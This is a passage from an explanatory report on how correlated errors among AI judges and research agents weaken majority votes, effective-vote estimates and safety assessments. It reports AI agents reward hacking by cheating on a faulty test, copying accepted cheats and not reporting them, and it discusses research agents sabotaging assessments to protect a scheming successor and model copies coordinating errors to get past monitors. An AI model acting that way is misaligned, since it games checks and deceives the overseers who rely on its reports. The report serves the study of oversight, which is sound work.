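Sampling from recorded use avoids the difference between tests and use. If the inspector chooses 300 outputs after people have used them, the model could not have known which ones would be checked. The bound then applies to real outputs, though any harm they did has already happened. The bound also covers only the sampled period, and a model that behaved well then can behave differently when a new opportunity arises.

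## Combining many reviewers or many studies

Developers can ask several reviewers about the same output and go by the majority, or draw one conclusion from many studies of the same model. Either method helps only to the extent that errors differ between the reviewers or between the studies.

### Why a majority beats its members

Suppose eleven reviewers each give the wrong verdict on 20% of yes-or-no questions, independently of one another. The majority is wrong when at least six of them are. The chance that exactly k are wrong is the number of ways to pick k reviewers out of eleven, times 0.2^k × 0.8^(11 − k). Adding this up for k from 6 to 11 gives a 1.2% chance that the majority is wrong. With three such reviewers the chance would be 10.4%, and with 21 it would be 0.1%. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority's accuracy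 approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

Now suppose that all eleven reviewers share a blind spot covering 20% of questions and are right about everything else. Each reviewer is still wrong 20% of the time, but now the majority is too, and adding a hundred reviewers with the same blind spot would not change that. If someone chooses only questions from the blind spot, the majority is wrong every time.

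Independence among reviewers offers less protection than it seems to against someone who chooses which questions to ask. Even if each reviewer's blind spot is unrelated to the others', six or more blind spots overlap on 1.2% of questions, and someone who knows which questions those are can ask only those.

| Reviewers' errors | Majority wrong on random questions | Majority wrong on questions chosen with full knowledge |
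|---|---|---|
| Fresh slips, 20% of the time on any question | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Separate blind spots of 20% each | 1.2% | 100% |
| One shared blind spot of 20% | 20% | 100% |

A questioner without this knowledge has to ask random questions. Finding one that the majority gets wrong takes about 86 questions on average if the reviewers have separate blind spots, and five if they share the same one.

### Effective votes

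Real reviewers usually fall between these extremes. The correlation between their errors, ρ, measures how much the errors overlap. For two reviewers who are each wrong on a share p of questions,

ρ = (share that both get wrong − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the reviewers always err together.

Suppose each of the eleven reviewers is wrong on 65% of the hardest tenth of questions and 15% of the rest, which is still 20% overall. Any two of them are both wrong on 6.25% of questions, instead of the 4% expected if their errors were independent, so ρ is 0.0225/0.16, or 0.14. This correlation raises the majority's error rate from 1.2% to 8.8%. Adding more reviewers raises the error rate towards 10%, because most reviewers are wrong on the hard questions and a larger panel is more likely to have a wrong majority on them.

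Correlation also reduces the number of effective votes. The share of n reviewers who are wrong on a question has a variance of p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For m independent reviewers, the variance is p(1 − p)/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The eleven reviewers are equivalent to 4.6 independent ones by this formula, which comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. Adding more reviewers with the same correlation can never raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 7.

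### How alike AI judges err

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which Gupta and Joshi cite, reports that nine leading AI judges carry about two effective votes. The judges, which came from seven model families, decided whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.2, independent votes.

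The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. In a simulation with similar individual error rates but independent votes, the panel was right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. More complex ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, apart from one unstable method. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

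People often disagreed about these sentences, so models that shared a different but defensible reading would all count as wrong. However, the panel also had only 2.0 effective votes on another task, where the correct verdicts were fixed. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators carry 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the sentence tasks.

Other studies have found similar overlap. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had models pick the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of judges to check labels for products in online shops, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts.

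| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five open-weight models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Three forecasting models | 0.77 | 1.2 |

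Few effective votes don't make a panel useless. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* did better together than any one of them did alone.

More capable models seem to err more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. The AI judges it tested also gave higher scores to models whose errors were similar to their own.

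Wrong answers can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions.

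Mistakes in the reference answers can also exaggerate the correlation between accurate judges' errors. Suppose that 4% of the reference verdicts are wrong, and that each judge independently misjudges 4% of all comparisons. Each judge then appears to be wrong 7.7% of the time, and the measured correlation between their errors is 0.46, even though their real errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues found that added label errors hardly changed the correlation among their open-weight judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of comparisons, so a few bad labels mattered less.

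### Choosing judges that differ

Combining models from different companies is a natural remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Correlations in *SynthAVE* were 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. In Kohli's panel, they were 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and each of the three most correlated pairs joined models from different families. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 tasks, but an average of 0.90 within a cluster of other models.

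Differences in capability may help more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between a frontier model and an open-weight one. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But gaining independence this way can reduce accuracy overall. The majority of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three frontier judges in the table.

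Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this trade-off. If two checkers accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers each have a 20% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving both error rates instead reduces it to 4.2%. In tests with classifiers that read the internal activity of 15 models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

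Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both checkers about a claim and, separately, its opposite, such as whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is greater. If both checkers accept both claims, they must share an error. But the test misses the error if both checkers consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, and a deceptive model could easily answer this way.

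### What pairs of reviewers don't reveal

A vote can't produce a right answer that no voter gave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 competition maths problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. No vote or other rule that picks one of the models' answers could have scored above 94.8%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3% of problems. With only 17 such failures observed, the true rate at which all 67 fail could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

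Chen proves that correlations between pairs of reviewers don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three reviewers are each wrong on 20% of questions, and any two are both wrong on 4%, as they would be if their errors were independent. If all three are never wrong together, the majority is wrong 12% of the time. If the third is wrong whenever the other two are, the majority is wrong 4% of the time. A developer who compares the reviewers two at a time would find no correlation in either case.

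### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents' errors can also become correlated when the agents see one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tricks such as returning the expected answer for that test, and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Most of the 17 experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

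When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, labeled to show whether the automated check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote original code, so a search for copied text would not have exposed the shared source of the cheating.

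Agents may cheat because acceptance signals permission or because the record shows them a method that works. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which supports the first explanation. But in another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats still cheated, which supports the second.

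Vaid also placed one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours without labels. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the cheat and 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the final figure was 12%. In teams, however, most agents ignored a warning once the cheat had passed the check.

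The effect has limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. All the tasks were programming problems with the same kind of fault, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Still, ten agents that reach the same result after reading one accepted solution may provide little more evidence than one. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

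### When sound studies add up to a wrong conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues apply similar reasoning to safety research. They imagine a programme in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research and help produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation of agents isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). In their argument, the agents that do the research aren't scheming themselves.

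An assessment that combines many studies can fail because individual studies contain errors that reviewers miss. Much of the work requires judgments with no clear test of success, such as how far a result from an artificial test model applies to a real one. The assessment can also fail when every study is sound but the researchers misjudge how the studies' uncertainties are related. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all depend on the same theory of how agents behave.

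Suppose there is a 50% chance that the new agent is scheming, and ten studies then find no sign of it. Each study has a 55% chance of missing scheming when it is present, and correctly reports that miss rate. An analyst who treats the studies as independent calculates that the chance of all ten missing it is 0.55^10, or about 0.25%, and so puts the probability that the agent is scheming at about 0.25%.

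But suppose the studies share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, every study misses the scheming, and if it is true, each study misses the scheming half the time. Each study still has a 55% chance of missing the scheming, but the chance that all ten miss it is now 10.1%, and the probability of scheming is 9.2%. Further studies based on the same assumption can't bring that probability below 9.1%.

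### Five reasons to expect worse errors from AI research

Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors would be harder to find when AI agents do the work. Only one of those reasons depends on the agents being trained to win reviewers' approval.

| Reason | What it requires | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization for approval | Training on reviewers' judgments | Experiments on simpler tasks, with disputed effect sizes |
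| Correlated research | Shared training, data or weights | Many measurements on short questions |
| Mistakes unlike those of people | Agents that work differently from people | Individual examples |
| Volume of research | Fast, cheap agents | Mostly arithmetic |
| Arguments people can't follow | Very capable agents | Little, as it concerns future systems |

Optimization for approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. It is the only one of the five that would disappear if developers stopped training agents on reviewers' approval.

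Shared training is enough to make research errors correlated, and the measurements on AI judges support this. Kohli's estimate for human annotators also suggests that people's errors overlap less than those of AI judges. But no comparable measurement exists for whole research projects. Optimization could increase the correlation, since agents trained with the same reward model inherit its biases. But errors can be correlated without optimization, and optimization may not always increase the correlation. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small judge models with reinforcement learning, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

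Bowkis and colleagues illustrate unfamiliar mistakes with an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model under test. A reviewer who looks for typical human mistakes could miss this. However, because people and agents tend to make different mistakes, a human reviewer is less likely to make the same one. Once people know about such a mistake, a simple program can often search for it.

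Dependencies between studies get harder to track as the number of studies grows. Ten studies form 45 pairs that might share an assumption, and 1,000 studies form about 500,000. Reviewers may also have less time for each study. Developers can base the assessment on a few key studies, but if an agent selects those studies, the developers have to trust its selection.

Formal proofs partly address the problem of arguments that people can't follow, because a program can check a proof that nobody understands. Gupta and Joshi point out that the check confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not mean what people intended. They cite an audit that reported 4,833 faults in five sets of formal problems, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

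### The case for careful automation

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), thinks "we have a real shot", although there are many ways to fail. He is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments, formal methods or both. Agents could do much of this work first, and the results could help people automate the rest safely.

A reader of the essay on LessWrong objected that capabilities research has objective measures of success, such as revenue, while people can evaluate alignment only with their own, possibly faulty, judgment. Researchers can also recover from a failed attempt to improve capabilities. Bowkis and colleagues make a related point about the history of science. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory corrected them, but an overly optimistic safety assessment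 could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the research that people can check will make the remaining judgments reliable. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research projects that are finished, so researchers know the results, but too recent to be in the agents' training data. They also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, which would show how much information the studies preserve. People could review the smaller set more thoroughly, and it would contain fewer hidden dependencies.

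### What deliberate sabotage would add

Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside, but sabotage would make the same weaknesses worse. In the example with ten studies, the shared assumption had only a 10% chance of being false. Research agents that wanted to protect a scheming successor could choose an assumption they knew to be false, or design every study to find nothing. Ten clean results would then be equally likely whether or not the successor was scheming, so the probability that it was scheming would stay at 50%.

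Copies of one model might not need to communicate to coordinate their errors, since they would tend to choose the same weak point. Measuring how often their errors coincide on ordinary questions wouldn't reveal such a plan, because the copies could answer those questions honestly. A majority vote among the copies wouldn't protect against it either. Adding a reviewer that isn't part of the plan helps only if its objection can stop the assessment, since the copies could otherwise outvote it.

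Random checks of finished studies still work if people or trusted models can recognise the sabotage. But if all the studies depend on one false assumption, repeating a few of them with the same methods would reproduce their results, so reviewers would have to test the assumption itself. To find out how well reviewers can do this, Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find the errors with AI help.
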